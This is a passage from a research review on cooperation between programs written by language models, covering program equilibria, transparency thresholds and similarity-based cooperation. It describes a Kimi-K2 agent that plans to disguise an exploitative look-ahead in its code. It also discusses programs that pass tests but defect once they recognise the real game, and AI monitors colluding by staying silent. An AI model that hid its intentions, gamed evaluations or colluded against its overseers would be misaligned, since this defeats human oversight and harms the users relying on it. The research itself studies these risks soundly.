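The most important difference between Duclaux and colleagues' population and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's is probably the quality of the available programs. DupocBot can recognise cooperators from their code without being fooled by defectors, whereas Kimi-K2's programs had only crude checks and read much less code after the first meta-round. A population without a program that can recognise cooperators this reliably has to rely on retaliation during the match. Retaliating programs need a larger initial share of the population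 to spread among defectors, and they are open to defection in the last round.

The results of selection also depend on whether programs or instructions spread. A successful DupocBot spreads as exact copies in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, but when a successful instruction spreads, each new agent writes or draws a different program. If one CPM agent wrote a CliqueBot, the CliqueBot would defect against other CPM agents because their programs would have different texts. In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues drew programs at random to keep selection from acting within an attitude, because they wanted to measure the typical behaviour that a prompt produces. If players had copied individual programs instead, the best of the 25 aggressive programs might have spread further than the average one did, and so might the best cooperative one.

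The form of selection affects how secure cooperation is once the population reaches it. Duclaux and colleagues' model has no random drift and introduces no new programs. Most of its cooperative populations contained CooperateBots, which earn as much as the others and, with drift, could become common enough for defectors to invade again. In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, random changes keep reintroducing selfish users, so cooperation has to survive continual invasion. Their games are also harder, because a program in a group of 64 cannot identify a defector and has little influence on the other players.

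Better selection rules or more information would not fully solve the problem, because results within one study also depended on which model wrote the programs. In the Public Goods Game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish programs maintained good welfare, partly because those programs were far more likely to cooperate in the first round. Groups of GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish programs came close to the worst possible result, even though the game, the instruction and the information were the same.

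## Hidden intentions and partial access to code

DupocBot can keep cooperation going in a population because no defector can pass its test, but most readers of code are easier to fool. An author may write code that looks more cooperative than it is, and a program may have access to only a few facts about its rival, not all its code. Conditional cooperation depends on telling cooperators from defectors, and both problems make that harder. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner printed one program whose author set out to mislead its rival, and Duclaux and colleagues worked out how much information a program needs about its rival for cooperation to last.

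### A disguise that stayed in the plan

A deceptive (DPM) agent wrote the Coin Game program described earlier, which contained a copy of its greedy rival's rule. The agent was playing a payoff-maximising (PM) agent in the ninth meta-round of seed 5. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner published both the agent's prose plan and its finished code, so readers can compare what it intended with what it submitted.

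In its plan, the agent first analyzed the rival's last program, which looked at its opponent's code only to check whether it used wrap-around movement, which the agent called "a meaningless flag". The agent decided to exploit the rival by looking one step ahead. It then wrote, "We will hide this capability in the delivered source", but most of the planned disguise did not appear in the code.

| What the plan asked for | What the finished program contains |
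|---|---|
| A decoy function, `naive_greedy_move`, that looks like a simple greedy rule | No such function |
| Comments that describe the method as a slightly improved greedy heuristic | No comments |
| No mention of simulation or look-ahead | Neither term |
| Two of the rival's own helper functions, to make the code look harmless and familiar | Functions with the same two names |
| Bland names such as `score_after` and `future_board` | `score_after` only |
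| Three rules for breaking ties between moves | None of them |

The look-ahead is a short loop at the end of the program that goes through the possible moves, calculates the rival's reply to each and compares the scores. Anyone who read those few lines would know how the program chooses.

The prompt for the programming stage forbids comments, which explains why they are missing but not why the decoy is, since the decoy would have been ordinary code. The model may have left it out because the plan described it as a placeholder that the program would never use. But the model also left out the tie-breaking rules, which had nothing to do with deception, so it may just have been simplifying the plan. Nothing in the code suggests that it refused to deceive.

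The disguise might not have helped much. The rival's program checked only for wrap-around movement, so it could not have detected the look-ahead during the match. The model that wrote the rival's next program might have detected it, but that model would also have seen how the match went. Bland names alone would probably not have hidden the look-ahead from it, since the best models performed only slightly worse on SPARC when every name was meaningless.

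This case shows that Kimi-K2, when its instructions permit deception, can devise a detailed scheme for disguising a program and then leave the scheme out of the code. It does not show how often either happens, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner picked the program for being interesting. It also shows why plans and code need separate checks. Only the plan revealed an intention to mislead, but it described a decoy that the exploitative program did not contain.

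### Changes that the rival cannot detect

A successful disguise lets an author change what a program does without changing what the rival learns about it. Duclaux and colleagues asked what happens to equilibria when authors can always do this.

They call the function described earlier a transparency map. It turns each program into the belief that the rival's program receives about it, which is a probability for each program in an agreed set. A map between full transparency and no information might reveal only which company built the program or whether its code contains a certain word.

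A player has undetectable deviations if a suitable replacement program always exists. More exactly, take any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that the player's program might receive, and any move x. There must be a program ρ that meets two conditions:

1. The rival's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π.
2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

According to the theorem, if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without random choices produce exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria without random choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

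Suppose, for contradiction, that two programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. Player 1 can switch to a program that defects but gives player 2's program the same input as before. Player 2's program still cooperates, so player 1 gets 5 instead of 3, and the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player's move is not a best response to the rival's move. Every equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium, as it does under full transparency.

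The argument applies to each player separately, so cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. That player must defect in any such equilibrium, and the other player then does better by defecting too.

A simple keyword check, for example, cooperates if the rival's code contains the word "COOPERATE" and defects otherwise. Its own code contains the word, so two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. But either author can switch to a program that always defects and stores "COOPERATE" in a variable it never uses. The other program still cooperates, so the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Requiring more keywords does not help if an author can include them all in a program that defects.

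CliqueBot also looks only at text, but it does not have this weakness, because only an exact copy can pass its check, and an exact copy cooperates. A check has this weakness when a defector can pass it, whatever the check examines.

| What the reader requires before cooperating | Can a defector pass? |
|---|---|
| The code contains "COOPERATE" | Yes, by including the word without using it |
| The code is identical to the reader's own | No |
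| The program cooperated in a set of test matches | Yes, if it can tell the real match from the tests |
| A proof that the program will cooperate with the reader | No, so long as the proof system proves only true statements |

The third row is Duclaux and colleagues' example. A program that has passed every test can still defect on any input outside the test set, so testing deters defection only if the program cannot distinguish the real game from a test. They compare this to AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

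The theorem describes an extreme case. A check that catches only some defectors can still support cooperation, as the earlier calculation for last-round defection showed.

Whether undetectable deviations exist also depends on which programs are available. Every group of programs that look alike to the rival must include at least one program for each possible move. With two moves, each group needs at least two programs, so a library of eight can form at most four such groups. A signal that sorts the eight into five or more groups therefore rules out undetectable deviations. An author who can write new code is not limited to those eight and will usually find a program that defects but looks to the rival like a cooperative one.

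### How much a program has to know

Duclaux and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of information at levels between full transparency and none. They kept the eight-program library and the payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) from their full-transparency experiment, but gave each program a belief about its rival instead of the rival's code.

Each program applies its usual rule to every program that the rival might be. It then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called the caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its rival is a program it would cooperate with. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation under this rule, because it can now cooperate with a rival that turns out to defect.

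The beliefs give more weight to programs that are closer to the rival's actual program. A program at distance d gets a weight of e^(−d/T), where T controls how blurred the signal is, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Duclaux and colleagues measured distance in two ways. The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of programs in the library against which they make different moves. The syntactic distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one program's syntax tree into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree.

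They measure both signals on the same scale from 0 to 1, called the transparency level, which is the share of the uncertainty about the rival's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a signal with a transparency level of 0.48 provides about 1.44 bits on average.

TitForTatBot, which does what its rival would do to CooperateBot, shows how the caution level works. With behavioural signals and T = 1, transparency is about 0.54. From the published outcomes of each pairing, one can calculate how sure TitForTatBot would be that its rival is a program it would cooperate with:

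| Actual rival | Probability of a program that TitForTatBot would cooperate with |
|---|---|
| CupodBot | 97% |
| DupocBot | 95% |
| TitForTatBot | 86% |
| CooperateBot | 86% |
| OBot | 76% |
| DefectBot | 30% |
| EBot | 14% |
| DBot | 13% |

OBot is the dangerous rival because it defects against TitForTatBot. At a caution level of 0.7, TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot and loses. At 0.8, it cooperates with a copy of itself but not with OBot, so two TitForTatBots can sustain cooperation. At 0.9, it does not cooperate even with its copy. With full transparency, TitForTatBot would recognise OBot exactly and its rule would make it cooperate, so in this case an imprecise signal combined with some caution protects it better than complete information.

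Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency in steps of 0.01 and found a sharp threshold at each caution level in the next table, below which no equilibrium was fully cooperative. At or above it, fully cooperative equilibria existed and every simulated population reached one, as all of them had under full transparency. For example, at a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every population cooperated fully at 0.48.

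| Caution level | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Syntactic signals need less transparency than behavioural signals at caution levels up to 0.7, but more at 0.8 and 0.9. A caution level of 1 requires full transparency because any blurred signal leaves every program in the library with a nonzero probability, and every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of them.

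Below the threshold, populations usually ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of transparency with behavioural signals: 0.03 at a caution level of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at 0.9. In these ranges, populations kept cycling among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%.

The single threshold also depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent would do to DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To find a proof of DBot's cooperation, DupocBot would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. The thresholds above are based on the assumption that it does not.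 If it does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

A larger limitation is that nobody in the simulation can write a new program. In a library of eight programs, similar code is a useful clue to behaviour. But an author who knew that rivals were judging programs by syntactic distance could change the one line that makes DupocBot cooperate. Oza and colleagues made harmful edits of this kind, and some models missed many of them. The thresholds therefore describe this library under these signals and are not estimates of how much language models need to know about each other.

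### Language models with partial or misleading information

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in an experiment that involved no code. The models were told only how similar they were to the other player, as a score from 0% to 100%, and each decision was sampled 10 times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

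With a score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, where it did so in 70% of its decisions, but it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Cooperating at a high score makes sense if a player expects a similar rival to reach the same move by similar reasoning. Suppose both players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the rival would also switch with probability b, defecting earns an average of 5 − 4b under the traditional payoffs, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when b is above one half. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this idea, which they acknowledge is controversial. The cutoff is also one half in their own version of the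 game. A player that considers only what its own move causes will defect at any score, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason this way.

Every player here has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations, because the score is fixed before the game begins and a model that defects does not change what the other player sees. The theorem therefore rules out cooperation in equilibrium, but six models cooperated anyway. In their reasoning, they mostly cited their own payoffs and the likelihood that the other player would think as they did, and seldom the two players' total payoff. An author who knew that a rival cooperated because of the score could exploit this by defecting.

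The models were also easy to mislead. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the similarity score came from. When the source was random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. In the first experiment, three models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

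The models made a different error when they judged similarity themselves. Each model read another model's answers and explanations on a benchmark and rated how alike they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models often gave different answers. When the similarity score was based on how often their answers matched, the models defected almost constantly, and the average payoff was 1.02 on a scale where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. When the models assigned the scores after reading each other's work, the average rose to 1.62. They gave consistently lower ratings when they saw only the answers, so the explanations seem to have made the other player look more similar than its answers did.

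Models that read a rival's complete strategy in prose do better, at least when the text is honest. Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat the 81 decisions from the nine-strategy tournament. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 decisions, respectively. The disagreements were all over borderline cases, such as whether one strategy's conditions counted as reciprocity.

Even rare misreadings can lose a player many points. On the tournament's logarithmic scale, sharing lowers a player's score by 0.68 points, while being wrongly refused by another player lowers it by 3.43, about five times as much. Authors therefore have a strong incentive to make cooperative strategies easy to recognise, and selfish authors have the same incentive to imitate them. Glass distinguishes strategies that react only to a rival's behaviour from those that also react to labels, style or keywords. The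 tournament rules banned secret handshakes, which are one form of the second kind. None of the nine strategies was disguised, so the high agreement between models is little evidence of how they would handle a disguise.

### Cooperation as a benefit and as collusion

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think cooperation between agents should be encouraged. Their examples are agents that look after a person's finances, negotiate supply contracts or handle refunds. Such an agent should not simply be generous with its client's money, but when two agents negotiate, both clients gain if the agents can find a deal that neither side has a reason to break. They also value readable programs because regulators and security teams can inspect them.

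Duclaux and colleagues model the same mutual cooperation as collusion, which they define as agents coordinating on an outcome that suits their preferences but defeats the purpose of the system they work in. They have in mind safety methods in which AI systems criticise or monitor one another. Two AI systems that can report each other's misconduct are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each always benefits from reporting but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. Silence is cooperation, reporting is defection, and the people who set up the system want both to defect.

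Whether cooperation between the players is good overall depends on who else it affects. With the traditional payoffs, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives the two players 4 more points in total. This is a clear gain if nobody else is affected, but an overall loss if other people lose more than 4 points, as they could when two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high. Both cases have the same payoff table because it lists only the players' points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave collusion to future work with more players, where two agents might join forces against a third.

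To encourage cooperation, a designer would give programs reliable evidence of how their rivals behave, while a designer trying to prevent collusion would want to let programs deviate undetected, so that a system could prepare to report its partner without the partner's program being able to respond. Human overseers can still read all the code, even if the programs cannot read each other's.

However, limiting what programs can read may not be enough to stop collusion. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem concerns the program that each player submits for a single play, but agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other based on the moves they observe. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, most models cooperated after seeing just one number. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against their users and that someone could manipulate agents with fabricated scores.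 A designer who wants two such models to report on each other would also have to consider what the models already assume about each other.
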